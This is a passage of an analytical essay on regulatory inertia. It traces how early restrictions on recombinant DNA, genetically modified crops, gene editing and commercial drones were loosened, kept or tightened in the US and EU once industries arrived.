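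Finally, legislatures are slow to change laws. Stanford GSB's *Why Politicians Have Incentives to Let Outdated Policies Linger* reports Callander's view that innovation can cause "policy decay", which gives politicians complicated incentives, and that businesses should be prepared for legislators not to respond for some time. This slowness preserves a law's wording better than its effect, because the technology keeps changing. Agencies change their rules more readily, as the histories of US regulations showed.

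### Four predictions

These theories lead to predictions that the history of particular rules could contradict.

1. Once firms are selling a technology, governments should loosen restrictions on it more often than they cut back rules that favour it, among rules of similar age. A liability shield that lawmakers removed against the wishes of a large, united industry would be evidence against this.

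2. Restrictions should start to give way when firms have sunk money into the technology, whatever the age of the rule, and those firms should be the ones asking for the change. It should happen sooner where a few large companies dominate. If restrictions change just as often in years when nobody is investing, the ordinary base rate is enough to explain it.

3. A restriction that lasts long after commercial arrival should have a constituency with money at stake, such as an older industry or firms that have paid to comply. Restrictions that benefit only the general public should be weaker, except after a serious accident. The exceptions would be especially informative, because they would point to some source of durability that these models leave out.

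4. Statutes should more often stay on the books while exemptions or new products reduce their effect, and agency rules should more often change in their text. Frequent outright repeal by legislatures soon after an industry arrives would suggest that inertia is weaker than it looks.

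## Genetic engineering rules relaxed by the bodies that wrote them

Genetic engineering is a long test of these predictions because scientists and officials restricted it years before anyone sold a product made with it. The United States began to loosen its laboratory rules within three years. The European Union tightened its rules on crops and agreed to loosen them substantially only in June 2026.

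### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria, a technique they called recombinant DNA. Some worried that it might spread antibiotic resistance or put cancer genes into harmless microbes. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, published a letter asking colleagues to pause the riskiest experiments. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology on early controls over several technologies, quotes David Baltimore of MIT, a member of the group, recalling of some experiments that "we didn't want to see them done at all". Most laboratories complied with the request. In February 1975 a larger meeting at Asilomar in California, made up almost entirely of life scientists, recommended extending the pause and proposed matching precautions to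 risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned the proposal into guidelines in June 1976.

People still cite Asilomar as proof that scientists can govern themselves, but an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology* argues that the scientists' restraint was a small part of a longer negotiation with people outside science. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) suggests that a model like the one for genetic engineering might suit AI that is widely accessible but could pose great risks.

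The guidelines combined two kinds of containment. Physical containment ran from P1, careful work in an ordinary laboratory, to P4, a sealed unit with airlocks and showers. Biological containment meant using bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory. EK1 was K-12, the usual laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. EK2 was a strain weakened further, so that no more than one cell in 100 million should survive outside, and EK3 was a strain whose weakness had been confirmed by tests in animals or people. Cloning random fragments of primate DNA, for example, required P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3. The NIH also banned some experiments, including cloning genes for potent toxins and releasing any modified organism into the environment.

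These rules were a condition of NIH funding, so they bound universities but not private companies, which said they would comply voluntarily. In 1977 and 1978, Congress considered several bills that would have covered everyone but passed none. The NIH could change the guidelines with only advice from its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, a public notice and its director's approval.

### Evidence or commercial pressure?

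| Date | What the NIH changed | The industry at the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 1978 | Exempted several classes of experiment, lowered containment for many others and let its director waive bans case by case | Genentech, a company founded in 1976, had made human insulin in bacteria three months earlier |
| January 1980 | Allowed most work with K-12 at P1 | No product on sale; Genentech sold shares to the public that October |
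| April 1982 | Replaced the remaining bans with a requirement for prior review | The FDA approved the insulin that October |
| April 2019 | Ended its committee's review of gene therapy trials | The FDA had approved the first gene therapies in 2017 |

About 4.5% of federal programmes change substantially each year. At that rate, only about one rule in nine would change substantially within two and a half years. The NIH guidelines did change within that time, and then changed twice more before the first product reached patients.

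The NIH justified the changes with safety evidence. In June 1977, specialists meeting at Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that K-12, after decades in laboratories, could not easily become an epidemic strain. NIH researchers then tried to produce the harm people feared by putting the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice, into K-12 and giving the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus, and in most tests they infected no mice.

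The historian Susan Wright argued in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that the specialists had narrowed the question to whether K-12 could start an epidemic, leaving out other dangers, such as those to laboratory workers, and that commercial competition helped to drive the relaxation of the rules. Her first point is a fair criticism of the evidence's scope. But the NIH relaxed its rules first and furthest for K-12, the organism the tests covered, and kept requiring strict containment for dangerous pathogens. If commercial pressure alone had driven the changes, they would probably have followed companies' products more closely.

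The NIH guidelines restricted cultures of more than ten litres because a spill from a large tank would be worse, but nobody can supply a drug from ten-litre batches. Eli Lilly, which had licensed Genentech's insulin, asked for an exception, and the NIH granted it before the drug went on sale. Genentech had already avoided the strictest requirements by building the insulin gene chemically instead of copying it from human cells. A rival Harvard team that worked with human genetic material had to take its experiment to a high-containment laboratory at Porton Down in England.

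Most of the demand for relaxation, however, came from academic biologists, whom models of lobbying by firms leave out. They had helped write the rules and had to work under them. In 1981 Baltimore, who had once wanted some experiments not done at all, proposed with a colleague, Allan Campbell, that the guidelines become voluntary. The committee rejected the idea in early 1982 and recommended a weaker but still compulsory version. Pressure from academics doesn't always succeed. The 14-day limit on embryo research also applied mainly to researchers, and it lasted for decades. But in this case biologists sat on the advisory committee and could point to their own experiments.

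The NIH also reviewed trials of gene therapy, which treats patients by changing the genes in their cells. The first approved treatment trial began in 1990. In 1997 the NIH gave up its power to approve trials, leaving that to the FDA, but its committee went on discussing new ones in public. After Jesse Gelsinger died in a trial in 1999, the NIH tightened the requirements for reporting and review. In 2016 it limited committee review to exceptional cases, and in 2019 it ended the review altogether, arguing that it duplicated the FDA's work. Gelsinger's death therefore delayed the end of NIH review but did not prevent it. The NIH kept its guidelines for laboratories, and in 2024 it tightened them for gene drives, which spread a modified gene through a wild population.

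### Cambridge

On the evening in June 1976 when the NIH announced its guidelines, Alfred Vellucci, mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on whether Harvard and MIT should be doing this research at all. The next month the city council asked for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 work, which it later extended. It also appointed a review board that met twice a week in public that autumn. According to Issues in Science and Technology, the council threatened a complete ban if the board could not agree on acceptable rules.

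Cambridge's ordinance of February 1977 was stricter than the federal guidelines. It added a city biohazards committee and regular inspections, and it banned P4 work in the city. Ann Arbor, Princeton, Berkeley, San Diego and other cities developed their own rules. Cambridge extended its ordinance to companies in 1981, and Biogen, one of the first biotechnology firms, opened laboratories there the next year. The city became one of the largest centres of the industry in the world, and it kept its permit system.

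The essay credits this success partly to the trust that public participation built. That is hard to establish, because Harvard and MIT would have attracted biotechnology companies under almost any rule, and Ann Arbor and Princeton did not become Genetowns. It is safer to conclude that a local restriction stricter than the national one did not drive the industry away. Companies may even have liked the permit system, because they knew in advance what they would have to do. In a town without one, they risked a fight with the neighbours after signing a lease.

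The ordinance restricted the technology before it was commercialized, and it survived after a rich industry arrived locally. It cost firms little each year, and its one outright ban covered experiments that few of them wanted to do.

### American crops and a rule that came back

In 1983 the NIH approved an outdoor test of bacteria modified to protect plants from frost, but a federal judge blocked it in 1984, and it did not take place until 1987. By then the White House had published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology (1986), which relied on existing laws rather than a new one. It made the Department of Agriculture (USDA) responsible for plant health, the EPA for pesticides and the FDA for food. According to the Congressional Research Service's *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026), a central principle was to regulate products by their characteristics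 and risks, regardless of how they were made.

In 1987 the USDA's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) issued rules for modified crops under plant-pest laws from 1912 and 1957. Anyone importing a modified organism, moving it between states or releasing it needed APHIS's permission if it contained DNA from a plant pest or if APHIS had reason to think it was itself a plant pest. The rules covered most early modified crops because engineers often used a bacterium that causes plant disease to carry new genes into the plant.

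The first genetically modified food crop, a slow-softening tomato, went on sale in 1994. APHIS had amended its rules three times by the end of 1993 and amended them three more times by 2005. According to a USDA notice in the Federal Register (2026), the six amendments exempted some microorganisms and a laboratory plant from permits, created a quicker notification procedure and let developers petition to have a crop released from regulation. They also tightened one point, by denying the quicker procedure to plants that make industrial compounds. As with the NIH, much of the loosening came before sales began.

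The USDA did not completely rewrite its rule until May 2020, 33 years after the original. The new rule, called SECURE, exempted plants with changes that conventional breeding could also have produced, and it replaced case-by-case review with a screening process that took about 41 days on average. The rule followed more than fifteen years of proposals and consultation, and more than 200 crops went through the new process, according to the American Society of Plant Biologists' *Federal Judge Vacates USDA Rule Regulating Biotech Crops*. Presidents of both parties ordered agencies to modernise their biotechnology rules, Trump in 2019 and Biden in 2022.

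On 2 December 2024 a federal court in California struck down the 2020 rule in a case brought by the National Family Farm Coalition. The court held that APHIS had violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make rules. The decision restored the pre-2020 rules. Crops that APHIS had already cleared kept their status, and the agency restarted the older procedures one by one between January and March 2025, according to its *Court Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations*. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond calls the lost exemptions a cornerstone of the 2020 changes in *USDA Reverts to Pre-2020 Regulatory Framework for Genetically Engineered Organisms*.

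So the rules written before commercialization outlasted their replacement, which had been in full effect for just over three years. But the restored rules still depend on the concept of a plant pest, so a gene-edited plant with no pest DNA may fall outside them. A developer can ask APHIS to confirm this through its "Am I Regulated?" procedure.

The USDA wants to loosen the rules again. In slides from February 2026, APHIS proposed multi-year permits, fewer shipping requirements and no second review of a product it had already cleared. The Congressional Research Service had reported plans for an interim final rule. By July the USDA was planning an ordinary proposed rule instead, but it had not published one by 3 August, according to *USDA's 2026 Unified Agenda Includes Biobased Product and Biotechnology Rulemakings* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026).

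In May 2026 the USDA had asked the public a more basic question, whether it should keep distinguishing between engineered and conventional organisms at all. In its Federal Register notice, the agency argued both that decades of reviews had revealed no distinct set of risks from engineered plants and microorganisms and that developers needed a predictable path to market. The notice drew 1,153 comments.

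Some agricultural groups oppose relaxing the rules too far. *Request for information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026), a comment on the Weed Science Society of America's website, urged APHIS to keep risk-based oversight, partly to protect international trade and public trust. The National Grain and Feed Association had complained that the 2020 rule was too broad and could disrupt trade. Companies that export grain to countries with strict rules benefit from knowing what is in it, so they have a financial reason to defend American oversight.

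### The European Union

The EU adopted its directive on releasing modified organisms in 1990, six years before modified soybeans began arriving in its ports. The directive covered organisms based on how they were made. A company applied to one national authority for approval, and if other countries objected to a favourable opinion, the governments voted. If they deadlocked, the European Commission decided.

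This procedure worked badly once there were products to approve. In January 1997 the Commission approved an insect-resistant maize that most governments had opposed, and Austria and Luxembourg promptly banned it. The dispute began months after the British government had admitted a probable link between mad cow disease and a fatal human illness, which badly damaged trust in official assurances about food. From October 1998 the EU approved no new modified organism for more than five years. Five governments declared in June 1999 that they would block approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing, and others also withheld support. No law ordered the halt, and the text of the 1990 directive had not changed, but its approval procedure now worked almost as a ban.

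The EU ended the halt by tightening the law. A 2001 directive limited each approval to ten years and required monitoring after sale, and two 2003 regulations added stricter rules on food, labelling and tracing. Approvals resumed in May 2004 with imported sweetcorn. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel, in a case brought by the United States, Canada and Argentina, found that the halt had caused undue delay. The EU later approved dozens of modified crops for import, mostly as animal feed, but EU farmers have grown only one on a large scale, an insect-resistant maize planted mainly in Spain. In 2015 the EU let countries ban cultivation for reasons other than safety, such as land use or economic effects, and seventeen governments and several regions did so.

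Gene-editing tools such as CRISPR, which biologists developed from 2012, can make small changes at a chosen place in a plant's DNA without adding genes from another species. The EU's 2001 directive exempted mutagenesis, meaning changes to an organism's own DNA, because breeders had long used radiation and chemicals to produce random mutations. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exemption covered only methods with a long safety record. Plants with a single deliberate change therefore needed full approval, even though plants with thousands of random mutations were exempt.

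After a study, the Commission concluded in 2021 that the law needed to change, and it proposed a new regulation in July 2023. The Parliament and the member governments reached a provisional deal in December 2025. Regulation (EU) 2026/1388, adopted on 17 June 2026, divides plants made with new genomic techniques into two categories. The European Parliament's official summary, *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026), describes the difference between them.

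- Category 1 covers plants with a limited number and type of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once officials have verified this, the plants escape most of the law on modified organisms, including its risk assessment and food labelling. Seed bags must still carry a label, and organic farmers may not use the seed.
- Category 2 covers more extensive changes. These plants still need a risk assessment, authorisation, tracing and labelling, and countries may ban their cultivation.

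Plants that tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide cannot enter category 1, however small the genetic change. These traits dominated the first generation of modified crops. Parliament asked for the exclusion, according to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026) point out in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* that the EU still has no comparable route for farm animals or microorganisms.

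According to the European Commission, the regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028, almost exactly ten years after the court's ruling. The Commission must first write the detailed rules for verifying a plant's category. The old law continues to cover gene-edited plants until the regulation applies.

| Rule | Adopted | Commercial arrival | State in late 2026 |
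| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIH guidelines | 1976 | 1982, insulin | Much weaker; the NIH last tightened a part of them in 2024 |
| Cambridge ordinance | 1977 | 1982, Biogen's laboratories | Kept, and extended to companies |
| NIH committee review of gene therapy trials | By 1990 | 2017, first FDA approvals | Ended in 2019 |
| USDA rules on modified crops | 1987 | 1994, tomato | Back in force after a court annulled the 2020 replacement |
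| EU directive on release | 1990 | 1996, imported soybeans | Replaced in 2001 by a stricter directive |
| EU 2001 directive, as it applies to gene-edited plants | 2001 | 2019 in the US, soybean oil | Applies in full until July 2028, then to category 2 with adaptations |

### Why the paths diverged

The United States and Europe both had a home industry, so the explanation that Coate and Morris's model of sunk investment would suggest does not distinguish them. In Europe, the British company Zeneca sold purée from modified tomatoes in supermarkets from 1996, and the German firms BASF and Bayer invested in crop genetics. The larger difference was in how many farmers grew modified crops. According to USDA figures, herbicide-tolerant varieties covered 17% of US soybean land in 1997 and 68% in 2001, so within five years most American soybean growers had a stake in them. The European halt began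 before many farmers had planted any. BASF announced in 2012 that it would move the headquarters of its plant science business to North Carolina, which fits the model's prediction that a restriction can be stable if it keeps firms out.

The regulation of 2026 is harder to explain this way, because Europe loosened its law with hardly any gene-edited crops of its own to protect. The change did have organised support from a coalition of 30 agricultural and food organisations, which welcomed the vote, according to ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026), a newsletter item from a body that promotes crop biotechnology. The Parliament's press release, *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026), listed competitiveness and less dependence on imports among the benefits. Henry Chaplin had made a similar case for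 relaxing the rules on cars in 1896. An industry abroad can create pressure to relax a restriction even when there is little industry at home.

Public opinion explains less of the difference between Europe and the United States than people often assume. In a 2010 Eurobarometer survey, 61% of Europeans disagreed that governments should encourage genetically modified food, but in a 2015 Pew Research Center survey, 57% of American adults said such food was generally unsafe to eat. Americans were less able to act on that view because for twenty years most of them could not tell from the label which foods were modified. Congress did not require disclosure until 2016, and in October 2025 an appeals court found fault with the USDA rule implementing the requirement. European shops withdrew modified products in the late 1990s as customers and campaigners complained. The campaign group GMWatch, in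 *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation*, itself attributes the near absence of modified crops in Europe to opposition from consumers and the market. If that is right, some of the effect credited to European law was due to supermarkets.

Safety evidence can't explain the divergence, because both sides had much the same evidence. In 2010 the European Commission reviewed more than 130 research projects it had funded over 25 years and concluded that biotechnology was not in itself riskier than conventional breeding. The EU did not relax its law for older modified crops then and still has not. The evidence mattered more at the NIH, where a committee of specialists could act directly on a mouse experiment. In Europe the decision depended on national governments that also cared about farming, trade and voters.

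The legal form of the rules explains much of the difference in speed. *Uncertainty, institutions and regulatory responses to emerging technologies* (Asquer and Krachkovskaya, 2020) compares how Europe and America responded to CRISPR. It argues that new technologies rarely meet a legal vacuum, since officials start by applying the rules they already have. At first, this inertia favored regulation in Europe and worked against it in America. Europe's rules covered a process of making organisms, so a court could extend them to gene editing without a new vote. America's crop rules applied to plant pests, so a new technique could fall outside them, also without a vote.

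The American cases support this within a single country. The NIH could change a condition of its grants with a signed notice, and it did so three times in six years. The USDA had to follow the full procedure for regulations and took 33 years to complete a full revision, which a court then struck down. That is a long time but not extraordinary, because at the base rate of 4.5% a year about a fifth of programmes would last 33 years without substantial change. The EU needed agreement between the Commission, the Parliament and a qualified majority of governments, which usually means 55% of countries representing 65% of the population.

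Europe's restrictions also gained defenders with a financial interest in them. Austrian food companies that sell under a "without genetic engineering" label need to trace their ingredients, and their association, ARGE Gentechnik-frei, warned in *Slowakei klagt gegen EU-NGT-Verordnung* (2026) that the new regulation creates large obstacles for them. Slovakia has asked the Court of Justice to review the regulation, and German organic breeders have brought a separate case in the EU's General Court, according to GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*. Both cases were registered by September 2026.

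A recent example is England, which loosened its rules on gene-edited plants after leaving the EU. In June 2026 the High Court found that the government's decision to drop mandatory labelling and tracing was irrational and unlawful, according to GMWatch's *Review 606*. The judge did not decide then what would happen to the regulations. *Gene-editing regulations face High Court remedy hearing* (Case, 2026) reported that the court would return to the question in November.

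## Drone rules opened by exemptions

The NIH relaxed its guidelines by rewriting them, whereas the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, kept a near-total ban on commercial drones and granted more than 5,000 exemptions in two years. It then adopted a general rule that closely resembled the exemptions.

### The 2007 notice

The FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Operations in the National Airspace System* (2007), a two-page policy notice, banned flying a drone in American airspace "without specific authority". Government bodies needed a certificate for their flights. Hobbyists could rely on voluntary guidance from 1981, which advised them to stay below 400 feet. Businesses needed an airworthiness certificate, as they would for an aeroplane, but the FAA was issuing them only experimental certificates, which did not cover flying for pay, and had issued just five. Some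 companies had been flying under the hobbyists' guidance, but the FAA made clear that the guidance did not cover them.

The FAA counted only about 50 companies, universities and government organisations working on drones, and the main public user was the Department of Defense. The agency was already studying lighter rules for drones that were small, slow and within the operator's sight. The rule it adopted nine years later follows that outline, so the FAA had considered relaxing some restrictions before there were many companies to ask for it.

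The ban got most of its legal force from older laws on crewed aircraft. Drones counted as aircraft, so they needed airworthiness certificates and licensed pilots. According to the FAA's *Operation and Certification of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016), a 1968 regulation also required pilots to "see and avoid" others from inside their own aircraft, which no drone pilot could do.

### The 2012 Act and the Pirker case

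In February 2012 Congress passed the FAA Modernization and Reform Act, which called for the safe integration of civil drones into American airspace by September 2015. It ordered the FAA to write a general rule for small drones, those under 55 pounds. Before that rule was ready, Section 333 allowed the government to approve particular drones whose size, speed and manner of operation made them safe, and to waive the requirement for an airworthiness certificate. Section 336 barred the FAA from making any rule about model aircraft that people flew for recreation under certain conditions, such as following a national hobby organisation's safety guidelines.

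In June 2013 the FAA sought a $10,000 fine from Raphael Pirker, a Swiss drone pilot who had been paid to film the University of Virginia in October 2011. It alleged that he flew through a tunnel with moving traffic, within about 100 feet of an active heliport, and straight at a person on a pavement, who had to dodge. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells (2014), Pirker argued that no aviation regulation applied to his model aircraft and that the 2007 notice was not binding.

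In March 2014 an administrative law judge, Patrick Geraghty, held that the 2007 notice was either a non-binding policy statement or an invalid attempt to make a rule without the required procedure (GPS World, *FAA Enforcement Action Dimissed against Commercial Drone User*, 2014). The FAA appealed the next day, which suspended the decision.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which hears such appeals, reversed the decision that November. In *Huerta v. Pirker* (2014), the board relied on the 1958 law that created the FAA, which defined an aircraft as any flying contrivance "now known or hereafter invented". This definition covered drones, much as the wording of the Locomotives Act of 1865 had covered cars, so the ban on reckless flying applied to them. The board sent the case back for a hearing on the facts and left the other legal issues undecided. Pirker then paid $1,100 without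 admitting a violation, according to AIN's *Pirker, FAA Settle Penalty for Alleged Unsafe Drone Operation* (2015).

Because the FAA had charged Pirker with dangerous flying, the case left open whether the 2007 notice alone could forbid a careful flight for pay. It did establish that the older aviation laws covered drones, which was enough to keep the ban in force. But the penalties were small. *Aerial Photography Company Settles With FAA Over Illegally Flying Drones* (Vanian, 2017) reports that SkyPan, an aerial photography company, faced a proposed fine of $2 million for unauthorised flights over New York and Chicago between 2012 and 2014, and settled for $200,000. By the time it settled, such companies could fly without an exemption.

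### More than 5,000 exemptions

The first exemptions went to the film industry. On 25 September 2014 the FAA approved six aerial photography and video companies backed by the Motion Picture Association, according to AIN's *Unmanned Aircraft Exemption Requests Now Exceed 50* (2014). A former deputy director of the FAA's Flight Standards Service had advised the applicants. Film-makers knew what drones could do because crews had used them abroad, including for a rooftop chase in Istanbul in the James Bond film *Skyfall* (2012). Some of the demand therefore came from an industry that had developed under other countries' rules, as had happened with British cars in 1896.

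| Date | Exemptions granted | How the FAA handled them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2014 | 6 | Reviewed each request separately; operators also needed a permit for each block of airspace |
| June 2015 | Over 500 | Since March, had given holders a blanket permit to fly up to 200 feet in most places; since April, had approved requests that resembled earlier ones by summary grant |
| August 2015 | 1,008 | Continued both shortcuts |
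| August 2016 | About 5,500 | Brought the general rule into effect |

The shortcuts greatly sped up approvals. In April 2015 alone the FAA granted 178 exemptions, more than three times as many as in the previous five months combined, according to researchers at Bard College. The busiest month was March 2016, with 851. Several thousand petitions were still waiting at any given time. In AviationPros' *It’s (a) Grand! FAA Passes 1,000 UAS Section 333* (2015), the FAA explains that summary grants were more efficient because they reused the analysis from an earlier approval.

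Know Before You Fly, a drone safety campaign, analysed the first 5,521 exemptions and found that over 90% of the recipients were small businesses. Most of them wanted to take photographs, often of houses for sale. Few of these firms could have afforded to lobby for the first approvals. This fits the argument drawn from Foarta and colleagues that a large player pays for lobbying and many small ones benefit, although here the large player was a trade association from an older industry.

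### What Part 107 allowed and kept

The FAA proposed its general rule in February 2015, received more than 4,600 comments, and adopted it in June 2016. The rule, known as Part 107, took effect on 29 August. Businesses no longer needed an exemption or an airworthiness certificate. Their pilots had to be at least 16 and pass a knowledge test, at an estimated cost of $150. Previously, pilots had needed a licence for crewed aircraft, which required at least 20 hours of flying for the most basic grade and 250 for a commercial one.

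The limits on the flights themselves stayed strict:

- The pilot or an observer had to keep the drone within sight, without binoculars or a similar aid.
- It could not go above 400 feet, except close to a structure, or faster than 100 miles an hour.
- It could not fly over people who were not involved in the operation, unless they were under cover.
- It could fly only in daylight or twilight, and had to give way to other aircraft.
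- Each pilot could fly only one drone at a time, and needed permission from air traffic control near most busy airports.

The FAA could waive most of these limits for an operator who showed that a particular flight would be safe. It added the waivers after companies and a federal small-business office complained that rulemaking would lag behind the technology. Amazon, which wanted to deliver parcels by drone, objected to postponing longer flights. But a coalition of airline pilots' unions called it "problematic" to accept a lower level of safety in the name of expedience.

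The law firm Cooley concluded in *FAA Releases Small "Drone" Rule* (2016) that the new standards loosened operating conditions very little beyond what the exemptions had allowed. Most of the change was in who could fly. Operators had previously needed individual approval and a pilot's licence, but under the rule anyone who passed a test could do the same work.

### How exemptions lead to a general rule

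Exemptions can weaken a ban in several ways. They produce a record of flights under known conditions, which an agency can use as evidence. They also lead firms to buy equipment and sign up customers, and those firms will want the permission to continue, as Coate and Morris's model predicts. Each approval makes the next similar request less work to grant and harder to refuse. As requests pile up, a general rule saves the agency time. ArrowData, which flew drones for television news, said publicly that it hoped the FAA would relax its limits as operators kept proving they could fly safely.

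Congress ordered a general drone rule in 2012, before the FAA had granted any exemptions under section 333, and the FAA proposed what became Part 107 when it had granted only a few dozen. The exemptions therefore can't explain the decision to write the rule. The FAA granted nearly all of them while it was finishing the rule, and it wrote that it had drawn on its experience with exemptions when it designed Part 107. They may have shaped the rule's details and made it harder to abandon.

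The safety record also covered only licensed pilots, because Section 333 did not exempt anyone from the pilot-licensing laws. The rule replaced the licence with a written test. The FAA argued that training in a crewed aircraft taught little about drones, which may be right, but the exempted flights provided no evidence for it.

The FAA's use of exceptions to inform new rules better explains the later changes. In 2016 the agency said it would use data from waivers to inform later rules, as it had with exemptions. Most of the waivers it then granted were for night flights. In 2021 it amended Part 107 to allow night flights without a waiver. The amendment also allowed some flights over people, depending mainly on how badly the drone could injure someone.

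The timing of the first relaxation is weak evidence that the arrival of commercial drones mattered. At 4.5% a year, about a third of rules would have changed substantially in the nine years between the notice and Part 107, even without a drone industry. Companies' requests and warnings to the FAA are better evidence. Film companies asked for the first exemptions, thousands of firms followed, and Google warned the FAA that a delay would waste the benefits of the agency's rule.

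### Flights beyond line of sight

The requirement to keep the drone in sight has lasted longest. It prevents most long-distance deliveries and makes inspecting pipelines or power lines expensive. *Beyond Line of Sight*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that most commercial drones still need an individual waiver to fly out of sight. The largest delivery companies have also obtained exemptions and airline-style certificates.

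In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a set of general rules for these flights, to replace what DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, called a "patchwork of waivers and exemptions". It covers low-altitude work such as deliveries, farming and surveying, but does not allow drones to carry people. Congress had wanted the proposal by September 2024. The FAA also missed President Trump's deadline of 1 February 2026 for the final rule, according to the news site DroneXL (2026).

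DroneXL attributes the delay to a dispute over right of way. Drones currently give way to crewed aircraft. Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position would have to give way to a drone in some circumstances, but not near airports or over the most densely populated areas. The FAA reopened public comments on this point in January 2026. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 3 December that the final rule had been under White House review since 10 July and that the legal deadline was 7 December.

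The limits that the FAA relaxed in 2021 mostly protected bystanders, who have no organisation. The line-of-sight limit protects pilots of small crewed aircraft, who have associations and would have to change how they fly or buy new equipment if it were relaxed. This fits the prediction that restrictions last longer when they protect a group with money at stake. But flying a drone beyond the operator's sight is also a harder technical problem, because something must replace the operator's eyes, and one case is not enough to separate the two explanations.

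The FAA is already collecting evidence for the next relaxation of its drone rules. It ran a pilot programme from 2017 to 2020 and a successor that ended in 2025. A further phase will examine flights at airports, in controlled airspace and across borders, according to *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration* (Daleo, 2026). Congress created the power to grant exemptions to fill the gap until a general rule was ready, but the power has outlasted that purpose. In 2018 Congress replaced section 333 with a similar provision, which it later extended to 2033.

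### Why the hobbyists' protection failed

The FAA tightened rules for hobbyists as it loosened them for businesses, though Section 336 was supposed to prevent the tightening. In December 2015, after an increase in reported safety incidents, the agency ordered owners of small drones to register, including people who flew only for fun. Registration cost $5, and failing to register could mean a fine or up to three years in prison.

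John Taylor, a model aircraft hobbyist near Washington, challenged the registration rule in court without a lawyer and won. In *Taylor v. Huerta* (2017), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the rule plainly violated the ban on "any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft." The FAA argued that it was only starting to enforce an old law requiring all aircraft to register. The judges replied that a new website, fee and set of penalties amounted to a new rule. They struck it down for model aircraft but noted that Congress could change the law at any time.

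Congress restored the registration rule in a defence bill in December 2017, seven months later. In October 2018 it repealed section 336, six years and eight months after enacting it. Hobbyists who follow a separate, lighter set of rules are still exempt from Part 107. Those rules require them to register drones above about half a pound, pass a safety test, stay below 400 feet in uncontrolled airspace and get permission to fly near most busy airports. Rupprecht Law, a firm specialising in drones, noticed that Congress had copied parts of the 2018 Act almost directly from the 2012 one.

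Section 336 did not last, partly because the people it covered had changed. Congress wrote it with members of model aircraft clubs in mind, who built their own aircraft and flew them at known fields. From 2013, shops sold ready-to-fly camera drones to people who had never heard of the clubs. Rules that favour the users of a new technology are supposed to gain defenders as it spreads, but these buyers had little reason to defend Section 336, since it saved them $5 and some paperwork and they could still fly without it.

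The commercial drone industry also wanted the rule repealed. Delivery and inspection companies wanted to make longer flights, but the FAA would not allow them until it knew what else was flying at low altitude, and a large group of drones was unidentified. The companies' trade groups pressed for repeal alongside airlines and pilots' unions, and the Academy of Model Aeronautics, the main hobby organisation, was almost alone in opposing it. The case is consistent with the prediction that an industry will protect rules that favour it, because this rule favoured hobbyists, whose interests conflicted with the industry's.

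The form of the law probably mattered too. Congress has to renew the FAA's funding and powers every few years, and each renewal gives opponents a bill they can attach changes to. Section 336 had no sunset clause, but Congress enacted it in one of these bills and repealed it in another.

### Remote identification

The repeal let the FAA apply remote identification to hobbyists. In 2016 Congress had told the agency to develop standards for identifying drones in flight, and in January 2021 the FAA required most drones to broadcast an identifying number by radio, along with the positions of the drone and its operator. Owners of older drones could attach a broadcast module, and clubs could apply for approved sites where members could fly without one. A drone retailer sued, arguing that constant tracking was a warrantless search, and lost in the D.C. Circuit in 2022.

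Drone operators were supposed to comply with the FAA's Remote ID rule by 16 September 2023. Three days earlier, the FAA announced that it would not enforce the rule until 16 March 2024, because broadcast modules were scarce and it had approved few of the flying clubs' sites. The rule's text did not change, and the delay lasted six months and had a practical cause, so it differs from the kind of non-enforcement that ends a rule.

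On the same day in 2021, the FAA published the identification rule and a rule relaxing its limits on flights over people. It required identification for sustained flights over open-air crowds. Businesses therefore gained permissions partly because all drone operators, including hobbyists, became easier to trace.

| Rule | Adopted | Commercial arrival | State in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
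| FAA ban on unapproved commercial flights | 2007 | 2014, first section 333 exemptions | Relaxed for small drones by Part 107 in 2016 |
| Section 333, exemptions | 2012 | 2014 | Replaced in 2018 by a similar power |
| Section 336, protection of hobbyists | 2012 | 2013, ready-to-fly camera drones | Repealed in 2018 |
| Registration of hobby drones | 2015 | 2013 | In force; annulled and restored in 2017 |
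| Part 107 | 2016 | 2014 | In force; relaxed in 2021, line-of-sight limit kept |
| Remote identification | 2021 | 2013 | In force; enforced since March 2024 |

Only the first three rules came before the technology's arrival. The date used to mark the start of commercial flights has the same weakness as the one for British cars, because the FAA itself decided when companies could first operate legally.

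### The European Union's drone rules

Until 2018, the EU left the regulation of drones lighter than 150 kilograms to national governments. Some governments, including France's in 2012, allowed commercial flights before the United States did. The EU's common rules, adopted in 2019 and in force since the end of 2020, came after commercial drones had arrived, so they are not evidence of how an early ban fares. They treat businesses and hobbyists alike and divide flights by risk. Low-risk flights, within sight and below 120 metres, need no approval. Riskier flights need an authorisation, or a declaration that the operator will follow one of the EU's published standard scenarios. The riskiest need certification similar to that for crewed aircraft.

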